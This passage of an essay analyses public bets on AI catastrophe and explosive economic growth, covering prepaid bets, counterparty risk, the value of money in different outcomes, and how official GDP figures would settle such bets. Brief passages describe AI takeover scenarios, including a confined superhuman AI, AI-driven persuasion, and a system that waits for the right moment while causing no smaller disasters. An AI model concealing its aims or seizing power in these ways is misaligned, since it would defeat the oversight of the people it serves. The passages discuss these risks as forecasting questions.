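Several people told Colbourn that he had made a bad deal. Zach Stein-Perlman argued under Grilo's post that Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%.

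At 10% for the full period, Colbourn would owe about €14,200, and at 15% about €16,700. Under the bet he owes €20,000 plus inflation, or about €22,300 if prices rise by 3% a year. The bet is more expensive partly because Grilo asked for no collateral. A cryptocurrency loan requires collateral worth more than the loan, and the lender can sell the collateral if its price falls. American credit cards, which are also unsecured, charge rates not far below Colbourn's.

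Stein-Perlman also pointed out that extra money helps someone who expects a catastrophe only if she spends it beforehand. If she expects to die in 2027 with €100,000 in the bank, she gains nothing by dying with €110,000, so she should spend her own savings before borrowing.

Colbourn also bet because he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than twice as much in 2028, and because he wanted to show publicly how serious he was. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger altogether, because a bet against someone broadly on his own side would attract less attention. One commenter thought it slightly bad to make a losing bet for publicity and present it as a statement of what one believes. Colbourn denied that his bet was a losing one, because he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay and expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

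His hopes for his investments undermine the bet as evidence about extinction, because anyone who expects to double their money in under four years should be glad to borrow at 20%, even if they think AI is harmless. The publicity argument is stronger. If a cheaper loan would have cost €14,200, the bet costs him at least €5,800 extra, but only if people survive. A bluffer who secretly put *q* at zero would expect to pay all of that extra for the attention, while someone who sincerely put it at 50% would expect to pay half.

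### Who would trust a doomed borrower?

Counterparty risk, the chance that the loser does not pay, is an unusually difficult problem for bets on catastrophe. A person who expects the world to end has little reason to keep savings for a repayment. One commenter thought it would be irrational for such a person to bet in good faith, because spending everything to prevent the disaster would matter more than a damaged reputation afterwards. Colbourn answered that this attitude, sacrificing shared trust for a short-term gain, had helped create the danger from AI. Grilo expected to receive about 90% of the potential benefit, and the 10% shortfall is more than 200,000 times his estimate of the extinction risk over the whole period.

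The believer could set money aside as a guarantee, but Yudkowsky objected that this defeats the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn received €10,000 and locked up €20,000, he would have €10,000 less to use before the supposed end of the world than if he had never bet. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his wealth anyway, because he gave humanity about an even chance of surviving beyond five years. Locking up money he already meant to keep is a smaller sacrifice, but the bet still gives him no extra money to spend.

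A house is more promising collateral, since its owner can keep renting it out. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental property if necessary, but he had heard that a court would probably not enforce such a contract. He also considered having an escrow agent hold the money until the bet ended, which would require someone both sides trusted. Another option he considered was an automatic contract on a blockchain, but it would have to hold cryptocurrency worth far more than the debt in case prices crashed.

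For the 2025 deal, bruce avoided betting language. He made a donation and Colbourn promised a conditional gift, under a legal template that others can copy. The first instalment was due after sixteen months, so bruce did not have to wait until 2028 to find out whether Colbourn would keep his promise. bruce cautions that the template does not guarantee enforcement.

All this weakens Caplan's jibe that he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. Lenders limit loans according to income and collateral, whatever the borrower believes. A believer who gives doom a 50% chance and borrows massively also faces, by their own estimate, a 50% chance of spending the 2030s in heavy debt. Caplan's point is stronger against anyone who is nearly certain of doom and names an early date.

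### Money after the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and Lifland, has a different objection to betting for money. He argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people trying to prevent a disaster should care about the last day they can still do much about it. He calls this the point of no return, and it could come years before an AI takes power.

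In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals will soon build and release their own. In another, much weaker AI systems earn so much money that slowing their development has become politically impossible. AI-driven persuasion could also make politics so tribal that warnings have no effect. In each case the economy might look fairly normal and a winner could still collect on a bet, but too late for the money to help prevent the catastrophe.

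In 2020 Kokotajlo put the chance of passing this point by 2030 at about 50%. He said money was valuable to him only before then, so no odds could make up for a later payment. A prepaid bet would solve the timing problem, and repaying with money he no longer valued would hardly hurt him. But he said he would be better off with a low-interest loan, and that he did not need money much and instead needed knowledge and help.

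Kokotajlo (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, therefore proposed some trades. He would pay a person with longer timelines to promise that, if they later came to agree with him, they would admit it publicly and give him a platform. Or he would pay for a recorded two-hour conversation, with the right to a second one later. His boldest idea was that the other person would spend a share of their working hours on his projects for five years, and he would then spend the same share of his on theirs for the rest of his life.

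Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, said he would accept the first trade but would admit a mistake without being paid. He offered his time at $1,000 an hour, so the conversations would cost up to $4,000, though he doubted that he or Kokotajlo would change his mind. He refused the exchange of labour because he expected to be ten to a hundred times less useful on research he did not believe in. Kokotajlo agreed with that criticism. He had already seen a flaw in the first trade, which lets the other person decide whether Kokotajlo was right and gives them a reason to say he was not.

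Another reader, Linch, replied that betting on short timelines is just one case of wanting money sooner than other people do, and suggested borrowing from people who share his concerns, against future income. That solves the problem of late payment, but Kokotajlo repeated that he was not after money.

His argument depends on what a person wants the money for. Someone betting for their own benefit could still value a win between the point of no return and the disaster, because it would pay for a house or a long holiday. Colbourn agrees with Kokotajlo that money arriving late does little to prevent a catastrophe, but he thinks money arriving early can do a lot, which is why a prepaid bet appealed to him. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues similarly that investors gain little from correctly predicting AI if they will soon be dead or very rich.

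### Betting on something that comes first

A prepaid bet can reveal more if the believer keeps the money in some scenarios where people survive. One believer in short timelines offered Grilo such a bet, choosing an event that should happen while people could still intervene. Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately and receive $75,000 if AI could not automate the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031.

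Let *m* be the chance that AI reaches this milestone in time, assuming that people survive. The believer repays with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*). If a loan would grow by a factor *L*, the bet is cheaper when (1 − *m*)*k* < *L*, or

*m* > 1 − *L*/*k*.

The extinction risk cancels, as before, but *m* does not. The proposed repayment included 4.5% annual interest and a premium of one fifth, so *L*/*k* is 1/1.2. Compared with a loan at that interest rate, the believer gains only if he gives the milestone more than a one in six chance, so his offer was evidence that he did. Grilo turned it down because the sum was a large part of his savings, and because he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031. He doubted that this would cause explosive growth.

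An older bet of Yudkowsky's also differs from a loan. A reader of Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. If nobody ever builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10, whereas a loan would have to be repaid. Ignoring interest, he expects to gain if he gives that combination less than a 1% chance. Unlike his later bet with Caplan, this one is some evidence of how survivable he thought such an AI would be, though he received only $10.

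### A million casualties

A bet on a disaster that would leave most people alive doesn't require prepayment. On the website Long Bets, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet that biological terrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400.

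Rees and Pinker set out their disagreement in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees feared that biotechnology was becoming cheap and widespread, so that a single mistake or a deranged loner could do immense damage. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a deadly virus. Both accepted that such catastrophes have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme cases are rare but not astronomically so.

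Pinker got good terms by waiting. Rees had been writing about the danger since 2002. If a 50% chance over the eighteen years to 2020 had seemed right to him then, and the yearly risk was constant, the chance over the last four years was only

1 − 0.5^(4/18) = 14%.

Pinker accepted at even money.

COVID-19 had killed 211,533 people by late April 2020, according to a blog post by Ostertag (2020), who was already asking which of the two men would win. The science writer Matt Ridley, in a Spectator article from late 2024, cites half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The death toll easily passed Rees's threshold, but his wording excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or jumped to people from an animal.

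In the first week of 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed at once to wait for better evidence. By June, calls for an investigation of the laboratory had grown, and they wrote that the bet might never be settled.

In 2022 they found a way to settle the bet. Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who believes that the virus leaked, reviewed the list and expected no such statement. The American, Canadian, Japanese, German and several other agencies had taken no position. China's was very unlikely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed.

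By then Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought a leak was more likely than not. Although a leak would mean that Rees's prediction had come true, Pinker expected to win. The rule set a deadline, but it made the result depend on whether officials would take a definite position.

### What a death toll leaves out

Even this bet was easier to settle than a bet on extinction would be. Both men were alive and able to pay, nobody disputed that there had been a million casualties, and the money was still worth about as much as before. Disasters short of extinction have also happened before, which gives bettors some basis for their odds. A bet on a fall in output has most of the same advantages. Karnofsky, for example, would win his bet with Caplan if gross world product halved.

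The drawback is that a disaster people can bet on is much smaller than the one that worries Yudkowsky. 80,000 Hours' review *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* guesses that a biological disaster starts to threaten civilisation when it kills about 10% of humanity. That is some 800 million people, 800 times as many as in Rees's bet.

How much a bet on the smaller disaster tells us about the larger one depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Suppose the chance that an event kills more than *D* people is proportional to *D*^(−*a*). An event 800 times as large is then 800 times less likely if *a* is 1, but only about 28 times less likely if *a* is 0.5 (800^0.5). Two people could therefore agree about the chance of a million deaths and still differ by a factor of about 28 on the chance that civilisation ends. For an AI takeover, even this extrapolation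 may fail, because a system waiting for the right moment might cause no smaller disasters beforehand.

Raising the number of survivors required for payment brings back the earlier problems. Colbourn's agreement with bruce requires payment only if more than a billion people are alive, so it technically covers catastrophes with survivors. But nearly nine in ten people would have to die to release him from paying, and the world would then probably have no working courts or banks. Nick Laing, who liked the arrangement, offered to do the same with a threshold of five billion. He doubted that this would make much difference, because anything that killed three billion people would probably kill most of the rest.

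## Do the odds show what the two sides believe?

MacAskill accepted odds of 4 to 1 on explosive growth, so he presumably puts the chance above 20%, but the bet would make sense whether he thinks it is 21% or 90%. Moll's side is worth taking for someone who thinks the chance is 19% or zero. The implied probability of 20% therefore lies somewhere between their two forecasts, and outsiders cannot tell from the odds how far it is from either one.

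Karnofsky was risking $1,000 to win $5,000, which implies that he put his chance of winning above one in six. A reader of Bet On It, Caplan's newsletter, asked whether the stakes also meant that he put it below a half. They don't, because someone who thinks he has a 70% chance is even happier to get 5 to 1 than someone who thinks he has 20%.

### When the winner is already rich

Even the lower limit can be wrong if money matters more to a bettor in one outcome than in the other. Let *m* be the relative value of money: how much a dollar is worth to a party if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it does not. A believer who stakes *s* to win *w* gains something worth *m* × *w* if she is right, and loses *s* if she is wrong. She should accept when *p* × *m* × *w* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *s*, which means

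*p* > *s* / (*s* + *m* × *w*).

At 4 to 1 with *m* = 1, she needs a 20% probability of explosive growth to take the bet. If a boom would make her so rich that each extra dollar was worth only a fifth as much to her, then *m* = 0.2 and she needs a probability of 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%. Someone who gave explosive growth an even chance would then be right to refuse the bet.

A sceptic with the same *m* should take the other side whenever he puts the probability of a boom below 56%. Suppose he thinks a boom is 40% likely and stakes $40,000 against $10,000. His expected win is worth 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000 to him. His expected loss is worth only 0.4 × 0.2 × $40,000 = $3,200, because he would pay it during a boom, when he could easily afford to. The bet is therefore worth $2,800 to him, even though he considers a boom twice as likely as the odds imply. Caplan subtitled a post about betting against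 explosive growth "I really hope I lose!", and a sceptic in this position could sincerely hope the same.

Two people with different values of *m* can bet against each other without disagreeing. Suppose both put the chance of a boom at 30%, and the odds are 4 to 1 against. The believer wants the money for a cause that would need it just as much in a boom, so her *m* is 1 and she will bet on a boom if she thinks its chance is above 20%. The sceptic's *m* is 0.2, so he will bet against a boom if he thinks its chance is below 56%. Both are glad to take the bet, and onlookers wrongly conclude that they disagree about how likely a boom is.

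The odds can also imply a probability outside the range between the two beliefs. Suppose a believer at 50% and a sceptic at 10% both have an *m* of 0.2 and want a bet on which both would break even at a probability of 30%. The sceptic then has to offer about 11.7 to 1, according to the formula. Onlookers would take that to mean a probability of 8%, which is lower than either party's estimate.

A value as low as 0.2 is extreme for the MacAskill–Moll bet. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and on that assumption *m* = 0.2 would require a fivefold rise in wealth. But MacAskill can win after one year of 15% growth, when the average American might be less than 30% richer. That makes *m* at least 0.77 and raises the minimum probability at which betting on the boom makes sense to only about 25%. *m* would be lower for someone who expected the boom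 to continue or who owned a lot of shares in AI companies. For someone who expected AI to take her job, *m* could be above 1. If it were 2, she could sensibly bet on the boom while giving it only an 11% chance.

Manheim was in a similar position when he bet on high unemployment. In the discussion under Grilo's post, he called the bet an effective hedge because he would win in a bad economy, when the money would be worth more to him. He staked $1,000 to win $2,000, so he needed a 33% chance of winning if *m* was 1, but only 25% if it was 1.5 and 20% if it was 2. Hedging could not have justified the bet if he had accepted the historical record, because at a 10% chance of winning he would have needed an *m* of 4.5. The winnings go to an organisation of his choice, so they protect his own finances only if they replace donations he would have made anyway.

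### Everything else a bettor owns

Kadane and Winkler (1988) studied this problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which examines when the probability an expert reports is the one she holds. They analysed three ways of eliciting it: lotteries; scoring rules, which reward forecasts by their accuracy; and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event occurs. All three work if the value of money to her is proportional to the amount. If it isn't, and she has something else at stake in the event, all three can give the wrong probability.

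A bet most resembles a promissory note. Kadane and Winkler found that making the payoffs on such notes very small brings the expert's reported probability close to the true one, but only if the expert has no other stake in the event. Nearly everyone has a stake in US economic growth through a job, a house or a pension. Reducing MacAskill and Moll's bet to a few dollars would therefore not change *m*, because *m* depends on what else they own and earn.

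Shares are the clearest example. Suppose a sceptic has $500,000 in a fund that would double in value in an AI boom. If the boom came, he would gain $500,000 on the fund and owe the believer $40,000 on the bet. The bet in effect insures him against a disappointing future, whereas a believer with the same fund would be adding to her existing gamble on a boom.

The economist Noah Smith used this point against Tabarrok's remark that a bet is a tax on bullshit. The LessWrong post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes Smith and attributes the mistake to looking at the risk of a single asset instead of the whole portfolio. Smith also demonstrated the point. According to Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, two people who bet with him each thought he was an idiot, but he had arranged the bets so that he could not lose.

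A bettor can profit whatever happens by finding two opponents who accept different odds. Say Sam stakes $200 against Carl's $1,800 that unemployment will reach 10%, and $1,600 against Ruth's $400 that it won't. If unemployment reaches 10%, Sam collects $1,800 from Carl and pays Ruth $1,600. If it doesn't, he collects $400 from Ruth and pays Carl $200. He makes $200 either way, so neither bet is evidence of what he thinks about unemployment.

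Smith and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen concluded that people's beliefs are better judged by their portfolios than by their bets. Caplan objected, in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, that Smith and Cowen should then be able to work out a random person's beliefs from that person's investments. Tabarrok added that there are far more possible futures than assets, and that most people have no portfolio apart from their own earning power. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado reports general agreement that much of what anyone owns is never traded.

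Caplan and Tabarrok are right where AI is concerned, because someone with a pension in an index fund could expect explosive growth in 2030, in 2080 or never. But Smith's objection still applies to anyone trying to interpret a bet, and the public terms of the bet between MacAskill and Moll don't disclose either man's investments. Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* recounts that Cowen once asked how commentators would feel about having to publish their portfolios. Few would like it, but a bet would be much more informative if the bettor did publish their portfolio.

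### What the terms can fix

Careful drafting can remove some of the other distortions. The table starts with MacAskill's $10,000 stake against Moll's $40,000 and changes one assumption at a time. The sizes of the changes are invented, and savings are assumed to earn 5% a year above inflation.

| Assumption | Believer needs a chance above | Sceptic needs a chance below | Does it apply to MacAskill and Moll? |
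|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 20% | 20% | – |
| Both lock up their stakes without interest until early 2034 | 29% | No chance is low enough | No |
| The loser has a one in ten chance of not paying | 22% | 18% | Possibly |
| A boom would settle the bet in 2030, not 2034 | 17% | 17% | Possibly |
| Publicity is worth $1,000 to each party | 18% | 22% | Possibly |
| A dollar is worth half as much after a boom | 33% | 33% | Possibly |

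Locking up the stakes would have made the bet unattractive to Moll, because his $40,000 could otherwise earn about $17,700 by early 2034, more than the $10,000 he stands to win. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* avoids this by requiring no escrow and calling the bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation". This creates a risk that the loser won't pay, but both sides are public figures who would be embarrassed not to, so a one-in-ten chance of default is probably too pessimistic.

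The terms also tie the stakes to the consumer price index. Without indexing, inflation would shrink both payments and leave the odds unchanged if prices rose equally fast in both outcomes, but an AI boom might have an unusual effect on prices. If AI caused prices to fall by 20%, Moll would owe $32,000. Indexing doesn't account for interest, so the fast-growth side still benefits from being able to collect early.

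MacAskill's winnings would go to charities working on AI safety or similar risks, whereas the other bettors would receive cash. His *m* therefore depends on how useful such a donation would be once a boom had begun. The money might be urgently needed by then, or it might come too late to make a difference.

A loser who approves of the winner's charity also, in effect, loses less than the full amount. Colbourn said in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he very much approved of Grilo's concern for animals, although he would have bet anyway. Another participant complained that betting to send a signal makes bets a worse guide to what people think.

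Publicity matters less as the stakes grow. In the table, $1,000 worth of publicity moves each party's limit by two percentage points. The same amount would move it by 0.8 of a point in one of Ho's two bets, where the stakes total $125,000, and by 0.4 of a point if the two bets together brought $1,000 worth of publicity. In a bet as small as Manheim's, publicity worth $300 would lower the limit from 33% to 23%.

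Small stakes leave room for showing off, but large stakes make the odds people will accept depend on their wealth, because people dislike risking money they can't spare. Someone with savings of $80,000 might stake half of it against a boom to win $10,000. If a dollar is worth half as much to her when she is twice as rich, she should take the bet only if she puts the chance of a boom below about 15%, even though the bet would break even on average at 20%.

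### Fair odds or a good deal?

Manheim said that his bet with Grilo was close to fair by his own estimate, and that he made it mostly to put his unusually pessimistic views on record, for himself and for others. Dan Keys, another participant in the discussion, disliked this and preferred that people make bets they expect to be very profitable for their size. He thought that some people are so eager to bet, because they see betting as virtuous, that they accept odds at which they expect to gain nothing, and that the public then learns less from the bet.

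Kwa agreed. Grilo had just offered him 2 to 1 on unemployment in 2029, which gives AI two more years to put people out of work. Kwa therefore reasoned that Manheim should have got 3 to 1 or better for 2027, and that such odds would have better reflected the midpoint between the two men's beliefs. Manheim replied that he would obviously have been happy with better odds.

Odds set at the midpoint between the two sides' probabilities give each side the same expected gain. If Manheim put the chance at one in three and Grilo put it at one in six, then at the odds they agreed, Manheim would expect to gain nothing and Grilo would expect to gain $3,000 × (1/3 − 1/6) = $500. At 3 to 1 with the same total staked, the break-even probability would be 25% and each would expect to gain $250.

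Keys has a good point about motives. When a bettor expects to gain nothing, a little publicity or a slight need for insurance is enough reason to accept, so acceptance is weak evidence of belief. These motives matter less when the bettor has a large edge. Kwa's argument is less convincing, because onlookers can't tell whether odds are at the midpoint unless they already know both beliefs. Bettors who are haggling also have a reason to hide their beliefs. If Ruth admits to thinking 25%, Carl will offer her worse odds than if she pretends to think 12%. Readers learned more about Manheim's belief from his admission that he had no edge than they would have from odds of 3 to 1. The simplest remedy is for both parties to publish their probabilities once they have agreed on terms.

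### What does a refusal show?

The subtitle of DeBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* is "because that's the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore". An offer made for that purpose can succeed even if nobody accepts it, since readers may take a refusal as a sign that the other side doesn't believe its own forecasts.

A post on Econlib, an economics website, compares this inference to small boys taunting a friend who won't pull a girl's ponytail. The boys assume he is afraid, but he may just be polite or kind. The writer adds that some of his reasons for not betting would not have applied to him at 30. An older or richer person may not care about winning a few hundred dollars.

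Grilo's negotiations with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who expects faster progress, show how two people who want to bet can fail to do so. Greenblatt thought $10,000, the most Grilo was offering to stake, might be too little to be worth the trouble. He then proposed the $50,000 prepaid bet on software engineering, which was too large for Grilo's savings. Grilo also expected shares to rise by about 10% a year. At that rate, $50,000 would grow to about $84,000 in five and a half years, so he would have done better to keep it invested even if he had been certain that Greenblatt would repay the agreed $75,000. Greenblatt also wasn't sure that writing precise terms was worth the time.

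Believers in short timelines may also decline a bet because of how much the money would be worth to them if they won. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at 3 to 1 in their own favour that AI would pass no more than one of a list of milestones by 2030. A reader objected that a lack of takers would prove little, because money would be worth much less to the winners if timelines really were short. A taker staking $1,500 to win $500 needs a probability of 75% if money is worth the same whether they win or lose (*m* = 1). If it is worth only a fifth as much when they win (*m* = 0.2), they need 94%, so someone who was 90% sure could honestly refuse.

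Cowen worries that expecting scholars to bet would be a tax on ideas. Caplan answers that it taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down after hearing good criticism. His answer is fair to someone who can respond to an offer by lowering her stated probability, but less fair to someone who stands by her estimate and dislikes gambling or has no money to spare.

The more often sincere forecasters refuse bets, the less a refusal suggests bluffing. Suppose 90% of forecasters who believe their own forecasts would turn down a given bet, as would 99% of those who don't. An observer who initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing should raise the chance of bluffing to only 52% after a refusal. If the forecaster accepts, the chance that she is sincere rises to 91%, so accepting the bet is much stronger evidence than refusing it.

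Refusing a bet is stronger evidence of what someone believes when she has few other reasons to refuse. If a commentator claims that mass unemployment is as likely as not, but turns down odds of 9 to 1 from a reliable opponent at a stake she chose herself, only an *m* below one ninth would justify her refusal. Few people would value money that little in a year of mass unemployment.

### The other person's willingness to bet

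People may also refuse a bet because somebody wants the other side. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people who would believe the same thing given the same information cannot knowingly disagree if they know each other's opinions, know that they know them, and so on without end. Econlib (2015) quotes a summary of this result by Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson. Each opinion reflects what its holder knows, so each person should keep revising their own in light of the other's until they agree.

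Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied similar reasoning to trade in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. They assumed that traders had already made every exchange worth making, including any useful insurance, before each received some private information. The only remaining reason to trade is the hope of a profitable bet, so if one trader is willing, the other has reason to suspect that the bet may be a bad one. If everyone is rational and interprets information in the same way, nobody who dislikes risk will trade. A colleague named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

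Their worked example illustrates the warning. The two traders are called Ruth and Carl here, and a hidden clue from 1 to 5 is related to whether some event will happen. Both know the probabilities in the table, but each learns only part of the clue.

| Clue | Chance of this clue and the event | Chance of this clue and no event | Ruth learns | Carl learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
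| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3, and Ruth and Carl consider an even bet that Ruth wins if the event happens. Ruth knows that the clue is 3 or 4, so she thinks the event is two-thirds likely. Carl knows that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the event is one-third likely. If neither thinks any further, both accept the bet.

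But Carl would refuse if the clue were 1, because he would know that the event was 80% likely. If Ruth learned "1 or 2" and Carl still accepted, she could work out that the clue was 2, which is bad for her, so she would refuse too. By the same reasoning, Carl would refuse on learning "4 or 5", because Ruth would accept only if the clue were 4. In the real case, Ruth knows that the clue is 3 or 4 and that Carl would refuse at 4, so his acceptance means that it is 3. At 3 the event has a 50% chance, so she has no advantage. Carl can work out that he has none either, so if they dislike risk even slightly, neither will bet.

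Real people do bet, and the theorem allows some of those bets. MacAskill and Moll may have started with different views about how economies respond to new technology, and before 2026 they had no obvious market in which to bet on a 15% year. The theorem doesn't rule out a first bet between such people, or one that serves as insurance for either of them. Even slight doubts about the other trader's rationality can also make large trades possible. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the statement of his theorem omits. One is that both people know, and know that they both know, which starting beliefs they share.

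How much weight to give an opponent's willingness to bet depends on what she might know. MacAskill and Moll argue mostly from published evidence, and neither can have inside knowledge of US output in 2033. A researcher at an AI company who offers to bet on a boom may have seen a model that outsiders have not. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a boom at 10%, and thinks she would be three times as likely to make the offer if a boom were coming as if it were not. Her offer should raise his estimate to 25%. If the bet requires him to risk four times what he could win, he should now decline it, although he still thinks she will probably be wrong.

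## How is the winner decided?

Two people who agree on odds still have to agree on how to decide who won. MacAskill and Moll tied their bet to one official data series and left as little as possible to judgement. Karnofsky let his opponent be the judge because he thinks official figures could miss much of what AI produces.

### An official figure

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* names the table in which the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes real GDP per capita. The agency normally estimates each quarter's figures three times, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third estimate. If it shows more than 15.5%, the fast-growth side wins at once, and later revisions do not change the result.

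A margin of half a point is usually generous. The agency's first and third estimates of quarterly growth typically differ by about 0.6 of a percentage point at an annual rate, which changes the level of GDP by only 0.15%. Errors would probably be larger in a boom, when companies and products would change faster than the surveys could track.

The rules slightly favour the fast-growth side, because any release can settle the bet. If the agency first reports 14% for a quarter in 2030 and raises it to 15.6% two years later, MacAskill wins. He also wins if it first reports 15.6%, even if it later cuts the figure to 14%.

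If the agency discontinues the series or the two sides dispute the result, a neutral arbiter will decide the winner. The bettors have not chosen an arbiter yet, which is a weakness because by the time they need one, each side will know which candidates are likely to favour it.

### An opponent's judgement

In the other bet, Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that world output quadrupled or halved. "Plausible" is a lower standard than "more likely than not", which partly makes up for Caplan judging his own bet. One of Caplan's readers joked that output might reach only 3.99 times its 2024 level, a near miss like the one in Caplan's bet on the European Union. Caplan had bet that no large member would leave before 2020, and he won because Britain left on 31 January 2020. Karnofsky would probably win at 3.99, because nobody can measure world output precisely enough to call a quadrupling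 implausible.

World output has no single official value. Economists can add up national economies at market exchange rates or adjust for price differences between countries. The second method gives more weight to fast-growing poor countries and often shows about half a percentage point more growth a year, which adds up to roughly 10% over twenty years. Caplan can consider both figures, as well as anything that autonomous AIs build in space for their own purposes.

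The risk is that the two men disagree about what is plausible, which is close to what they were betting on. If Caplan cannot judge, the substitutes he chose are, in order, Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma. Alex Tabarrok commented in Marginal Revolution that he would side with Moll, which suggests that he leans towards the sceptics, though it doesn't make him dishonest.

A substitute would only name the winner, because the stakes are void if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled. At average American death rates, the chance that at least one of two men, one in his early fifties and the other in his early forties, will die within twenty years is very roughly 30%. Healthy professionals die at lower rates, but there is still a real chance that nobody will collect.

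### A good that becomes almost free

Suppose people spend $1 of every $100 on translation, buying ten pages at 10 cents each. AI then cuts the price by 99%, to a tenth of a cent per page, while all other prices stay the same. People now order a hundred pages for a total of 10 cents, leaving $99.90 for everything else, up from $99.

To calculate real growth, statisticians have to value both years' purchases at the same prices. At the old prices, the hundred pages are worth $10, so output rises from $100 to $109.90. At the new prices, output rises from $99.01 to $100. The Bureau of Economic Analysis takes the geometric mean of the two growth ratios.

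| How statisticians record the change | Real growth |
|---|---|
| At the old prices | 9.9% |
| At the new prices | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean, price falls in one step | 5.4% |
| Geometric mean, price falls in four equal percentage steps | 2.0% |
| Translation becomes free and disappears from the accounts | 0% |

The economy starts and ends in the same state in the third and fourth rows. The fourth row differs because the official index is chained, which means that statisticians compare each quarter with the one before, using up-to-date prices, and multiply the results. Most of the increase in pages happens after translation has become cheap, so it gets less weight in a chained index.

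In the last row, people use a free chatbot and spend the whole $100 on other things. If the former translators found no other work and total spending fell to $99, recorded GDP would shrink by 1%, even though people had ten times as many translated pages.

### Quality, new goods and the limits of "conceptually"

GDP does not show most AI output separately. If a law firm pays for an AI service, GDP includes it only in what the firm's clients pay, to avoid counting it twice. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) therefore try to measure AI as a separate sector. They estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, more than 140% a year.

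Adjusting for quality makes the growth in AI output far larger. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of running AI at a given level of performance falls by 94% a year, whereas statistical agencies regard falls of 20–30% in fast-moving technologies as outliers. With this adjustment, AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. They assume that companies split their computing about equally between developing models and running them, which outsiders can't check. They also acknowledge that better test scores may not bring equal gains in economic value.

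A decision about quality could settle a bet on growth. In a chained index, a sector adds roughly its average share of spending times the natural logarithm of the factor by which its output multiplies. Suppose AI services sold to final buyers averaged 4% of spending over a year in which their output rose 21-fold, or by 2,000%. They would add

0.04 × ln 21 = 12 points,

and together with 2% growth in everything else, that would bring total growth to about 15%. If statisticians recorded a price fall of only 25% while spending on AI rose by 140%, measured AI output would rise 3.2-fold and total growth would be about 7%. MacAskill could win or lose on the same events.

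AI is still well short of such a large share. Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) puts the whole AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, or less than 1% of the US economy, and much of its output goes to other businesses. But at recent growth rates, the sector could become large enough well before 2033.

New goods cause a different problem, because they can slow growth while making people better off. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that at first produces only food, growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year once they are established. If people spend half their money on each, real growth is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%. Growth has slowed, even though people have as much food as before and music as well.

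Trammell told Epoch AI in a podcast interview that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and in 2025, but where people invent the microwave and the iPhone in a different order. Measured growth over the 75 years can differ, because it depends on how much people were spending on each product while its supply was growing fastest. The two growth figures are guaranteed to match only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same share of their income on each good at every income level. The interviewer, Anson Ho, objected that the work done in physics also depends on the path taken, and physicists still call it a quantity.

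This dependence on history matters more to Karnofsky's bet than to MacAskill's, because spending patterns change less in one year than in twenty. Trammell agrees that GDP follows prosperity well over short periods within a country. Caplan's wider remit doesn't solve the problem, because although he can add production that statisticians overlooked, there may be no single true figure for how much "conceptual" output has grown.

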